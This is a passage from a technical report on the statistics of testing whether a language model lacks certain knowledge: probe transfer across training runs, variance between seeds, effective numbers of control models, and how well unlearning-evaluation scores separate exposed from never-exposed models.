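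McCann also argues that the rotations are completely random, and asks readers of the blog post *Features of SAEs are universal* to scrutinise this claim in particular. The claim is hard to reconcile with the finding that, at most layers, autoencoders trained on different runs had dictionary directions that matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. If the coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among some 4,000 directions should have a cosine below 0.2. The directions may have matched because the autoencoders started from the same initial weights and changed little in training. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared starting seed explains an earlier report of matching features in Google's Gemma 2 models.

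Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its output, did not transfer between runs either. McCann built three on one run (for sentiment, names and the size of numbers), and they changed the output of the other runs 1.8 to 10 times as much as that of the original. The measure, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives the size of a change but not its direction, so it doesn't support McCann's description of the effect as inverted. McCann expects that rotating the vectors first would fix the problem, but has not yet shown this.

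In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested probes more directly. Their models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, differ in size and not in seed, so a rotation between their activations is impossible. They instead fitted a more general linear map plus an offset, then passed the larger model's activations through it to a probe trained on the smaller model. Averaged over eight yes-or-no classification tasks, this was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model directly. But when the second half of the larger model continued from the smaller model's mapped activations, its prediction loss was 27% higher than normal. Probes for fairly simple distinctions can apparently tolerate a rough alignment.

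Linear maps worked less well in a study of BERT. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned all 25 MultiBERTs runs on three classification tasks. They then mapped one model's last-layer activations into another model's space and had the second model classify the result. With linear regression, accuracy was 37%, 54% and 46%, close to the 33%, 54% and 42% they got from random activations. An invertible neural network, which can also learn nonlinear mappings, reached 76%, 74% and 86%.

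This could mean that fine-tuned BERT models differ by more than a linear map can undo, but the linear baseline may also have been poor. On the training data of two tasks, another linear method came closer to the target than the regression, even though a proper least-squares fit should come closest of all linear maps. Ren and colleagues also found that the runs differed more in the deep layers than in layers 1 to 6, and that fine-tuning roughly doubled the largest differences. A tester who has to use one model's probe on another is probably safer doing so at an early layer and before fine-tuning, provided the knowledge is readable there.

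A probe can become outdated even within one run. McCann applied an autoencoder trained at one checkpoint of a Pythia-70m run to another, using step 3,000 and the final step. Explained variance was −0.86, compared with 0.91 for an autoencoder on its own checkpoint, and a rotation raised it to only 0.73. This result covers one pair of checkpoints at one layer, but it is consistent with the subspace angles in *PolyPythias*, which had not reached zero by the end of training.

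### Retrained and fixed probes in an absence test

If the tester trains a new probe on each control and on the tested model, differences in direction don't distort the comparison. The score measures how well a probe can recover the target knowledge from that model, regardless of the coordinates that represent it. The labelled examples, the complexity penalty and the rule for choosing the layer have to be the same for every model.

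A threshold set from controls probed at one fixed layer would be too low for a tested model probed at its best layer. If a tester tries 24 layers and keeps the best, and the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of two points, the best score will be about four points above the average by chance. The gain would be smaller in practice because real layers are correlated, but it would not disappear. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids the problem, as does using a weighted average of the layers learned in training.

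Retraining, like elicitation, can add some knowledge of the subject, in this case through the labelled examples. The complexity penalty limits how much is added, and the controls account for what is still added.

Training several probes on a single control cannot replace using several controls. In an appendix, *The MultiBERTs* (2021), the paper that introduced those BERT runs, measures the gender bias of five coreference models trained on top of each pretraining run. The averages for the runs were 0.45 ± 0.11. If the pretraining run had made no difference, averages of five would have varied by only ± 0.05. The researchers then trained 25 more coreference models on a subset of the runs, and a difference of 0.203 between two of the runs was statistically significant (p = 0.009). Gender bias is an unusually noisy score, but a tester who had retrained the coreference model many times on one run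 would have missed most of the variation.

A fixed probe is much riskier. Suppose a tester trains a probe on an exposed model and applies it unchanged to the controls and the tested model. The controls will score around chance, as they should, but so may any other model from a different pretraining run, including one that has the knowledge. The test would then pass every such model. Misalignment between runs can also push some controls well above or below chance for reasons unrelated to knowledge, which would distort the threshold.

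Running the test on an exposed model shows whether the probe carries over between pretraining runs only if that model comes from a different run than the one used to train the probe. The probe will work well on the original model even if it fails on models from other runs.

A fixed probe is easier to defend if the tester first aligns the models, as Chen and colleagues did. The tester would presumably fit the map between the models on ordinary text that both were trained on. Such text seldom activates a direction for rare technical knowledge, so the map may not carry that direction over. The tester could check this with a second exposed model, but retraining the probe is simpler and doesn't depend on the map.

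### From grammar to knowledge the controls never saw

The finding that retrained probes score alike rests mainly on grammar and other linguistic tasks. Nearly every document contains nouns, verbs and names, so every run trains on a huge number of examples of them. Scores also have little room to differ when a task is easy enough for all runs to do well. Dangerous knowledge appears in few documents, and models trained on it may well differ more in how clearly they represent it.

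In *Subspace Chronicles*, results for semantic tagging varied more than those for part-of-speech tagging, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute to the many small classes in semantic tagging. Probes for named entities, which depend more on knowledge of the world, kept improving after 100,000 steps, when most of the grammatical tasks had levelled off. On question answering, the probes mostly stayed around the 50% expected from guessing, even late in training. The researchers think the linear probe was too simple for the task. A low probe score can therefore result from a weak probe as well as from missing knowledge.

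There is even less evidence about never-exposed controls, because these studies used an untrained network as their baseline. A never-exposed control will probably score higher than an untrained network, because its general knowledge can help a probe guess. A threshold based on the untrained network would therefore probably be too low.

A tester also can't use the spread from the linguistic tasks, because a probe's answers are largely random when the model lacks the target knowledge. Chance alone gives a score near 50% a standard error of 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 yes-or-no test items, and 3.5 points with 200. Variation between pretraining runs adds to this error.

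## Sources of variation and what counts as one independent control

A tester with three control models can produce thirty scores by training ten probes on each control or repeating the elicitation ten times on each. These scores count as fewer than thirty independent controls, because scores from the same pretraining run share the effects of random variation in that run. The effective number of controls depends on how much of the variation arises in pretraining and how much arises later.

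### The layers of a score

Chance affects a score at several stages, and some of them cost far more to repeat than others:

| Source of variation | What changes | What a repeat takes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | initial weights, data order, rounding on the hardware | a complete new pretraining run |
| Later fine-tuning | order of the examples, any newly added weights | a much shorter training run |
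| Probe or elicitation | the probe's initial weights, the elicitation seed | usually minutes or hours |
| Sampling of answers | random choice of words in the reply | generating the answers again |
| Choice of test items | which questions the test contains | writing new questions |

On a fixed set of questions, the variance of a single score is the sum

σ² = σ²_run + σ²_tune + σ²_elicit + σ²_answer

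Suppose a tester has n pretraining runs, fine-tunes each one f times, repeats the elicitation e times on each result and samples the answers a times. The average of all the scores then has variance

σ²_run/n + σ²_tune/(nf) + σ²_elicit/(nfe) + σ²_answer/(nfea)

Cheap repeats shrink every term except σ²_run/n, which falls only with more pretraining runs.

Answer sampling is the easiest source of variation to deal with. It disappears if the tester compares the probabilities of fixed answers, as in the cloze format. When the model writes its own answers, the noise from sampling can be large. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), a study of training recipes, found that answer sampling caused most of the noise within one protocol, but that some noise came from training and would remain however many answers were sampled.

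Turning scores into yes-or-no verdicts makes this noise worse. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained 60 small game-playing agents and tested each three more times. About ten pairs of training seeds were enough to detect a ten-point difference in success rate. For the verdict "the agent learned the task", 76% of the variance was evaluation noise, and detecting the same difference would have taken about a hundred pairs. A tester should therefore keep the controls' scores, not just the number that passed.

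Fine-tuning can add more variation than its short length suggests. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with new seeds while keeping the data, settings and benchmark fixed. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the benchmark's usual error bar (±3.4 points for 1,000 questions).

### Why the unit is the run and not the seed

Researchers disagree about which part of the pretraining seed matters more. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024) lists two studies that found a larger effect from initial weights and one that found a larger effect from data order. The answer may not matter much, because training amplifies almost any small difference. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit in a network's initial weights produced as much disagreement between runs as using a new seed, and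 Jordan replicated this result.

In language models, changes to the initial weights and to the data order seem to affect the same benchmarks. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports on ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. Across benchmarks, the variation in scores within each group had a correlation of at least 0.9 with how much scores fluctuated between the last checkpoints of a single run.

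Hardware adds variation that the seed doesn't control. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. As *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains, a graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, and the result depends on the order in which it combines them. If a difference of one bit is enough to change the course of training, two runs with the same seed can produce different models.

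*Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) gives an extreme example. Repeated runs of a small trading agent with one seed covered about 70% of the range covered by a hundred seeds. The agent generates its own training data as it learns, which probably magnifies small differences, so this result is weak evidence about language models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that language models' per-prompt refusal rates correlate at 0.984 between models that share a pretraining run and at 0.811 between separate runs on the same data. They also found that runs repeated from the same seed agreed barely more than runs with different seeds.

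A developer can force the hardware to add numbers in a fixed order, which makes a run repeatable but slower. This doesn't reduce the differences between seeds, and it is unnecessary for an absence test, where the tester wants controls that show the full range of chance outcomes.

Biologists' standard rule is to count independent cases by experimental unit, which the methods guide *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines as the smallest entity that can receive a treatment independently of the others, however many measurements the researcher takes from it. For a never-exposed control, the treatment is training without the target knowledge. If that knowledge would normally come from pretraining, one control is one pretraining run, and ten probes on it are ten measurements of the same unit. If the knowledge would come only from fine-tuning, the unit can be a fine-tuned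 copy, which takes far less compute to produce. By this rule, the two filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* count as fewer than two independent controls if, as seems likely, they share their first 500 billion tokens of training.

Counting repeated measurements as separate units is called pseudoreplication, and it makes results look more certain than they are. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and then measured their offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46% of these experiments, and only 22% had clearly replicated the right unit.

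### Seventy-five training seeds with ten repeats each

The most detailed measurements of how variation divides between training and later steps come from image classifiers. Studies of unlearning often run the unlearning method three, five or ten times on a single trained model. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, instead tested 18 methods on models with ten different sets of initial weights and found that few of the methods worked consistently. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, used 75 training seeds and applied each unlearning method to every trained network with ten unlearning seeds.

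The networks learned to sort small photographs into classes, and the unlearning methods then tried to remove either a whole class or a subclass. The main measure was forget accuracy, which is accuracy on test images of the class that the network should have forgotten. For I training seeds with J unlearning seeds each, the variance of the average result is

var = (1/I) (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J) = (σ²/I) (ICC + (1 − ICC)/J)

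where σ² = σ²_train + σ²_unlearn, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between training runs:

ICC = σ²_train / (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn)

An ICC of 0 means that a repeat on the same trained model is as informative as a new model. An ICC of 1 means that repeats on the same model add nothing. The results for forget accuracy, averaged over several forgotten classes, differ greatly between methods:

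| Unlearning method | ICC, whole class | ICC, subclass |
|---|---|---|
| SSD, corrected code | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LFSSD, corrected code | almost no variation | 1.00 |
| LFSSD, original code | almost no variation | 0.90 |
| SSD, original code | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| UNSIR | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Random Labels | 0.09 | 0.18 |

SSD and its variant LFSSD shrink the weights that matter most for the forgotten class. Once Lanyon and colleagues had corrected a fault in the published code, neither method involved random choices, so ten unlearning seeds on one trained network would all have given the same result. Between training seeds, however, forget accuracy after SSD had an average variance of 455 in the whole-class experiments, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points.

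Random Labels is at the other extreme. Most of its variation comes from training the network on the forgotten images with random wrong labels. Its ICC of 0.09 for whole-class forgetting means little because forget accuracy hardly varied in that setting.

Lanyon and colleagues also retrained networks from scratch without the forgotten class. These networks, which are equivalent to never-exposed controls, typically varied less between training seeds than the unlearned networks did. If this also holds for language models, the scores of never-exposed controls will span too narrow a range for testing a model that went through unlearning, and an unlearned model that has lost the knowledge could score above every control.

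A small experiment with a language model supports the same conclusion but is much weaker evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, with five seeds. They applied each unlearning method only once per seed, so the experiment can't separate the two sources of variation. All five models started from the same pretrained Llama, so none of the variation comes from pretraining. With some methods, the results covered nearly the whole possible range, but one of the two measures is a p-value for the difference between the unlearned model and a model that never saw the facts, and p-values vary widely even when there is no difference.

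### How many controls repeated scores are worth

The variance formula converts repeated scores into an equivalent number of independent controls. With n pretraining runs and m scores from each, the variance of the average is

(σ²/n) (ICC + (1 − ICC)/m) = σ² (1 + (m − 1) ICC) / (nm)

The average of k independent controls with one score each has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of controls:

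k = nm / (1 + (m − 1) ICC)

The divisor is called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses the same expression to calculate how many more students a trial needs when it randomizes whole seminar groups, because students in the same group resemble each other.

Suppose a tester has three control runs, repeats the elicitation ten times on each, and the ICC is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 30 scores are equivalent to 30/8.2, or about 3.7, independent controls. More repeats would barely help, because the equivalent number of controls can't exceed the number of runs divided by the ICC, which is 3/0.8 = 3.75. A tester who treated the 30 scores as independent would underestimate the standard error of the average by a factor of √8.2, or almost three.

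Repeats provide more independent information when the ICC is lower. Based on the subclass figures from Lanyon and colleagues, ten repeats on one trained network are equivalent to 3.8 independent scores for Random Labels, 1.9 for UNSIR and 1.3 for the original SSD.

No published study seems to give the ICC for eliciting missing knowledge from never-exposed language models, so 0.8 is only an illustration. The gender-bias results in *The MultiBERTs* allow a rough estimate for a different score. Averages of five coreference models from the same pretraining run had a standard deviation of 0.11 across runs. Averages of five models drawn at random from all the runs had a standard deviation of 0.05, so the standard deviation for single models was about 0.05 × √5, or 0.112. This is barely above the 0.11 for the run averages, so nearly all the variance lies between pretraining runs. The implied ICC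 is about 0.96, though the published figures are rounded and the true value could be somewhat lower. At 0.96, three runs with ten repeats each would count as only about 3.1 independent controls.

Estimating the ICC from the same three runs is unreliable. If three runs with ten repeats each give an estimate of 0.8, and the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.99, so the effective number of controls could be anywhere from 3.0 to 5.8. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on variance components, has a similar example with simulated data, where the estimated variance between three language models is 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

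The effective number also applies only to the average of the control scores, while a threshold depends on their spread as well. Three runs provide three draws from the distribution of pretraining outcomes, however many probes the tester trains on each. With only one run, the standard deviation among its repeats would be √(1 − ICC) times the true standard deviation, or about 45% of it at an ICC of 0.8. A threshold based on those repeats would be far too close to the average.

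It is probably safest to average the repeats for each control and use one number per pretraining run, as *The MultiBERTs* recommends for repeated fine-tuning. The tester must then average the same number of repeats on the tested model. At an ICC of 0.8, the average of ten repeats has a standard deviation about 9% smaller than that of a single score, so a threshold built from averages would be slightly too strict for a tested model scored only once.

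### How many repeats to run

Repeats can still be worth their cost, because they are so much cheaper than pretraining. Let c_run be the cost of a training run and c_repeat the cost of one repeat. A fixed budget C pays for n = C/(c_run + m c_repeat) runs, so the tester minimises

(σ²_run + σ²_repeat/m) (c_run + m c_repeat)

Here σ²_repeat is the variance between repeats on the same run. The minimum, rounded up as Lanyon and colleagues do, is at

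m* = ⌈ √( (1 − ICC)/ICC × c_run/c_repeat ) ⌉

In their image experiments, where training took only a few times as long as unlearning and scoring, this came to between one and five repeats per trained network. For language models, the ratio is much higher. If a pretraining run takes 1,000 times as much compute as an elicitation attempt and the ICC is 0.8, m* is √250 rounded up, or 16. The 16 repeats add 1.6% to the compute for each run and make the run worth 1.23 independent controls instead of 1. The repeats are worth doing, but they don't replace another pretraining run.

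The formula minimises the error of the average, and a tester more concerned with the spread should put even more of the budget into separate runs. Some scores vary so much that estimating either the average or the spread is impractical. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that estimating average forget accuracy after UNSIR with a confidence interval one point wide would require 736 training seeds on average for a whole class, with three unlearning seeds each.

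### Whether the differences between runs are real

Jordan's work on image classifiers suggests a reason to take this variation less seriously. Much of the difference between runs may come from the particular questions in the test and have almost nothing to do with which model is better.

Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by 0.02 points, so their advantage was nearly all luck with particular images.

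Runs made their errors almost independently from one image to the next. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one difficult image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would classify both images correctly; the actual figure was 21.83%.

This suggests a way to estimate how much runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Jordan takes the variance expected from independent changes, where p_i is again the chance that a run answers question i correctly, and subtracts it from the observed variance:

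σ²_true = N/(N − 1) × [ Var(score) − (1/N²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i) ]

For the fully trained networks, the result was a standard deviation of only 0.03 points. By this measure, the networks were almost equally good, and the differences in their test scores came from the finite test set.

An absence test still has to allow for the full 0.15 points, or the equivalent, because the threshold applies to a score on fixed questions. If one never-exposed control happens to guess well on those questions, the tested model may do so too and fail the test without having the knowledge, even if another set of questions would have evened out the luck.

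The model that Reveron-Fonseca used for game maps makes the point exactly, with test items in place of maps. If a model answers each of N items r times, its score varies between training runs with variance

V = σ²_quality + σ²_run×item/N + σ²_noise/(Nr)

σ²_quality covers real differences between runs, σ²_run×item covers each run's tendency to do better on particular items, and σ²_noise covers random variation in repeated answers to one item. Overall item difficulty has no term because the controls and the tested model all answer the same items. Jordan found that σ²_quality is close to zero for well-trained image classifiers, which leaves the run-by-item term. Using more items would reduce that term, but adding controls would only make the estimate of it more accurate, since the tested model is itself a single run.

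There are also reasons to doubt that σ²_quality is close to zero in an absence test. Jordan found real differences between runs in three situations:

- Networks trained for only four passes had a standard deviation of 0.56 points on the test set, and an estimated 0.52 points of that was real.
- BERT-Large, fine-tuned 1,000 times on one task, had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, with 2.08 real. For the smaller BERT-Base the figures were 0.80 and 0.21.
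- On three sets of images that differed in kind from the training images, the real variance was at least six times as large as on ordinary test images.

The last of these is the most worrying for an absence test, because the test's questions are about a subject that the controls' training data left out. Models never exposed to the subject may well differ more on these questions than on ordinary benchmarks.

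Madaan and colleagues' results for 7-billion-parameter models also contain some real variation. Applying Jordan's subtraction to their figures gives a standard deviation of at least about 0.7 points for BIG-Bench Hard and 0.4 for MMLU in letter format. These are minimums because the published averages give only an upper limit on the part that comes from independent changes. The MMLU figure probably comes from the letter preferences already mentioned, so it hardly counts as real variation.

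### When the choice of questions matters

The tester can ignore the choice of questions when asking only whether a model scores like the controls on this test, but must account for it when claiming that the model lacks knowledge of the subject. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which is variation in the answers to given questions, from data noise, which is variation due to which questions were drawn. Repeating the test or training new seeds shows only prediction noise, because the questions stay the same. Wang considers that sufficient only when the specific questions are all that matters. A model could match its controls on 200 virology questions and still know something about virology that none of them covers.

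*The MultiBERTs* gives an example in which resampling both runs and test items changes the conclusion. The researchers compared two ways of reducing gender bias, with 25 pretraining runs for each, on a test covering 60 occupations. To judge whether the difference could be chance, they repeatedly resampled their results. The difference looked clear when they resampled only the pretraining runs (p = 0.005) and borderline when they resampled only the occupations (p = 0.053), but resampling both gave p = 0.132. A tester who wants to make a claim about a whole subject can also resample runs and questions together, if there are enough runs.

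## Experiments with populations of never-exposed models

Few studies of missing knowledge have enough runs to resample. The largest populations of never-exposed models come from research on unlearning and privacy, where researchers have trained ten, thirty or more than a hundred comparable models without some piece of data. That data was a class of photographs, a set of invented facts or a single web page, but never a dangerous subject. These populations still show how models without a piece of knowledge score on the kinds of test one would use to show its absence, and how low a false-positive rate a given number of controls can support.

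### Ten classifiers retrained without one class

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, asked whether unlearning leaves a model in the state it would have reached without the deleted data. In their main experiment, the unlearning methods had to remove airplanes, one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, from a small image classifier. As controls, the researchers trained ten classifiers on the other nine classes, each with a different seed. They also held out one more retrained model to check that their procedure would pass a model trained without airplanes.

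The retrained models label no airplanes correctly, and neither do most of the unlearned ones, so accuracy can't tell them apart. Yong and colleagues instead compared activations in the layer just before the output, mainly with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

X and Y hold two models' activations on the same images, with one row per image. XXᵀ and YYᵀ contain each model's similarities between pairs of images, so CKA is high when both models group the images in the same way. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change these similarities, so CKA can compare models from different seeds without aligning them first.

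Four of the six measures are versions of CKA. The other two are cosines between the shift in average activation from the original model to the tested model and the shift from the original model to a control. The ten controls form 45 pairs, and the values for these pairs give a reference interval for each measure. The researchers then redrew the ten controls with replacement 10,000 times and counted how often a tested model fell outside the recomputed interval. They called a difference "detected" if this happened in at least 95% of the redraws, reported no sign of one at 5% or less, and treated anything in between as inconclusive.

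| Measure | Interval from the ten controls | How often the held-out model fell outside |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, airplanes | 0.777 to 0.836 | 0.09% |
| CKA, other classes | 0.914 to 0.936 | 0.10% |
| CKA, airplanes, along the direction of the retraining shift | 0.654 to 0.793 | 0.03% |
| CKA, airplanes, at right angles to that direction | 0.767 to 0.835 | 0.08% |
| Cosine of shifts, airplanes | 0.934 to 0.960 | 17.96% |
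| Cosine of shifts, other classes | 0.439 to 0.654 | 1.97% |

The held-out model passed on five measures and was inconclusive on the sixth. Its average cosine on that measure was 0.956, close to the top of the interval, so it probably fell outside because it resembled the controls unusually closely. It would presumably have passed under a rule that counted only low values against a model. Of the seven unlearning methods, six failed on every measure, and the seventh failed on four and was inconclusive on two.

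The outside rate measures how much the verdict on one model depends on which of the ten controls are used to build the interval. It is not a false-positive rate, which is the share of never-exposed models that the procedure would wrongly flag. Only one such model was tested, and the 45 pairs add little information because each control appears in nine of them. Holding out each control in turn would have given ten more tests, though not independent ones.

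The spread among the controls may also be too small. The CIFAR-10 models started from weights already trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with different classes. If all ten started from the same weights, they are closer to ten fine-tuned copies of one model than to ten separate pretraining runs.

A model can fail a measure without having any leftover knowledge, as the cosines show. If the average activations of the original model, the tested model and the control were unrelated to each other but equally spread out, the cosine between the two shifts would be about 0.5, because both shifts subtract the original model's average activations. The interval for the other nine classes contains 0.5. Unlearning, however, changes the original model directly. If that change is unrelated to how the controls differ from the original, the cosine will be near zero, however large the change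 is and whether or not any knowledge of airplanes is left. Yong and colleagues claim only that the unlearned models are inconsistent with retraining.

Their linear probe is closer to a test of knowledge. They trained it on each model's activations with all ten labels, including airplanes. It recognised 98.2% of airplanes from the original model's activations and 45.1% from a retrained model's, where chance is 10%. Features that a model learns from nine classes evidently help a probe to recognise a tenth. Among the unlearned models, the probe scored between 46.0% and 83.4%. Scores near the top of that range probably indicate remaining knowledge, but those near the bottom are impossible to judge because the researchers report the probe's score for only one of their ten retrained models.

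### Recovery after brief retraining

Yong and colleagues also tried to restore the missing class by fine-tuning models on five airplane images. They counted the passes through those images (epochs) until each model recognised 90% of the airplanes in the test set.

| Model | Recovered | Epoch of recovery | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed controls | 7 of 10 | 44 to 48 | 36% to 58% |
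| Unlearned with SSD | 3 of 3 | 25 to 35 | 79% to 83% |
| Unlearned with POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15 to 16 | 77% to 78% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4 to 5 | 0% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | not applicable |

Seven of the ten controls reached the mark, although their CIFAR-10 training had included no airplanes. They had no earlier knowledge of the class to recover, so they must have learned it from the five images. A tester who took reaching the mark as proof of hidden knowledge would have had a false-positive rate of about 70% here.

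Speed is more informative, because a model that still has part of the knowledge should need less training. The SSD and POUR-D models that recovered reached that point well before the fastest control, and they kept much more of their accuracy on the other classes. This is decent evidence that some of the knowledge remained, though it would be stronger with more than three runs for each method, each on a separately trained network.

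Recovery speed can also mislead. The SCRUB models recovered fastest, but by then they got none of the other classes right, so they were probably labeling every image an airplane. The controls had also lost a lot of accuracy, and some of their recovery may have happened the same way. A fair comparison would measure speed among models that keep similar accuracy on the other classes.

A failure to recover also does not show that the knowledge is gone. Amnesiac failed to recover in all three runs, yet the probe recognised 74.7% of airplanes from its activations. The narrow range of 44 to 48 epochs leaves out the three controls that never recovered, so a tester who wants the full spread of recovery times has to count them as slower than 48 epochs.

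### Thirty language models with the facts and thirty without

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) investigated which scores can be used to determine whether a language model has knowledge of a set of facts. They used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions on each of 200 fictitious authors. The target knowledge was the answers to the 400 questions about 20 of these authors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to make 30 models that were exposed to this knowledge and 30 that never were.

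The exposed models learned the target facts from the original questions and answers, paraphrased answers, or biographies. The never-exposed models trained on data about the other authors, either alone, with wrong answers to the target questions, or with biographies of real celebrities. For each pool, the researchers combined the three data variants with five learning rates and saved a model from each run after five epochs and again after ten, which gave 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 models.

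All 60 models started from the same pretrained Llama, so the 30 models in each pool are not separate pretraining seeds, and the researchers did not deliberately vary the seed. If the two checkpoints come from the same fine-tuning run, as seems likely, each pool contains only 15 runs. A fine-tuned copy is a reasonable unit here, because the invented facts could only have come from fine-tuning. But the differences within a pool come mostly from deliberate changes of recipe, and without repeated seeds nobody can calculate an intraclass correlation from them. The spread could be wider or narrower than the spread from chance alone.

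The researchers measured how well each score separated the pools by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen exposed model scores higher than a randomly chosen never-exposed one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = (1/(n₊n₋)) Σ_i Σ_j [ 1(s_i > s_j) + ½ · 1(s_i = s_j) ]

Here s_i is the score of exposed model i, s_j is the score of never-exposed model j, and n₊ and n₋ are the sizes of the two pools. An AUC of 1 means every exposed model scores higher than every never-exposed one, and 0.5 means the score distinguishes the two pools no better than chance.

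*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) computed the same twelve scores on pools of the same design. The table shows both sets of results.

| Score | What it measures | AUC, 2025 | AUC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | probability of a right answer relative to a similarly worded wrong one | 0.95 | 0.947 |
| Min-K | membership test based on the least probable words | 0.93 | 0.907 |
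| LOSS | membership test based on average prediction loss | 0.93 | 0.902 |
| ZLib | the same, adjusted for how compressible the text is | 0.92 | 0.867 |
| Extraction Strength | how little of the answer the model needs before it completes the rest | 0.92 | 0.891 |
| Exact Memorization | share of the answer's words predicted correctly | 0.90 | 0.817 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | word overlap between the reply and a reworded answer | 0.89 | 0.832 |
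| Jailbreak ROUGE | word overlap when the reply has to begin as if complying | 0.83 | 0.757 |
| Probability | probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.816 |
| Min-K++ | a standardised version of Min-K | 0.81 | 0.816 |
| ROUGE | word overlap between the reply and the original answer | 0.79 | 0.722 |
| Paraphrased Probability | probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.707 |

Each AUC summarises 900 pairs of models. Truth Ratio ranks about 45 of them in the wrong order, and ROUGE in the 2025 results ranks about 189 in the wrong order. If the scores in both pools were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold halfway between the two pools' averages would misclassify about 12% of each pool with Truth Ratio and 28% with ROUGE.

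ROUGE probably does badly because the models that trained on wrong answers learned how the answers are phrased, and word overlap rewards phrasing as well as facts. Truth Ratio compares two answers with similar phrasing, so most of that advantage cancels out. Training on wrong answers may even make Truth Ratio look better than it is, because it makes the wrong answer more probable than it would be in a model that had never seen the question. These controls can expose a weak score, but a developer's filtered model would not have trained on wrong answers, so a threshold based on these controls could be too high or too low.

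The top few scores are hard to rank. With 30 independent models in each pool, an AUC of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.03, and these models are not independent. The two studies' results for Exact Memorization differ by 0.08 even though the studies share a design, so details of how a tester computes a score can matter as much as which of two good scores the tester chooses.

Dorna and colleagues set the threshold for each score at the value that classified the most models correctly. This treats a false positive and a miss as equally bad, and it doesn't hold the false-positive rate at any chosen level. They also chose the thresholds using the same models whose separation they were measuring, which makes the classification look somewhat better than it would on new models.

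They then used the thresholds to pick out unlearned models that seemed to lack the facts, and trained these for one epoch on the target questions. To allow for what the epoch itself teaches, they divided a never-exposed model's gain by the unlearned model's gain and capped the result at 1. With ROUGE the average was 0.48, so in a typical case the never-exposed model gained about half as much as the unlearned one. Lee and colleagues repeated this with a formula that also penalises an unlearned model for gaining too little. Their average for ROUGE was 0.203, which corresponds to an unlearned model gaining almost nine times as much as the never-exposed model. But they used only one never-exposed model for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much the gains of such models normally vary.

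A score that separates the pools well in one setting may not do so in another. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, ran the same kind of test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. Truth Ratio, the best of the twelve scores on TOFU, reached only 0.814 there, while ROUGE rose to 0.870. Simple quiz-style scores did poorly, with classification accuracy at 0.604 and fill-in-the-blank accuracy at 0.626. The best of the 13 scores, at 0.991, was a statistical test that compares the model's Truth Ratios with those of a never-exposed reference model. The worst was Min-K++, at 0.586.

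### Scores from inside the model

Lee and colleagues' own score relies on activation patching, which means replacing some of a model's activations with those of another model and watching what happens to its answers. They begin with an exposed model that knows the target facts. At one layer, they replace its activations at the positions where it predicts the answer with those of a never-exposed model, and they record how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. This fall, Δ_l^control, shows how much of the fact is present at layer l in the exposed model and absent from the control. They then do the same with activations from the tested model to get Δ_l^tested. The result for one question is

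UDS = Σ_l Δ_l^control · clip(Δ_l^tested / Δ_l^control, 0, 1) / Σ_l Δ_l^control

where the sums include only layers at which the control causes a fall of more than 0.05. A UDS (Unlearning Depth Score) of 1 means that the tested model's activations are as useless for answering as the control's, and 0 means that the fact is intact. High values are therefore a sign of missing knowledge, the reverse of the twelve scores in the table above.

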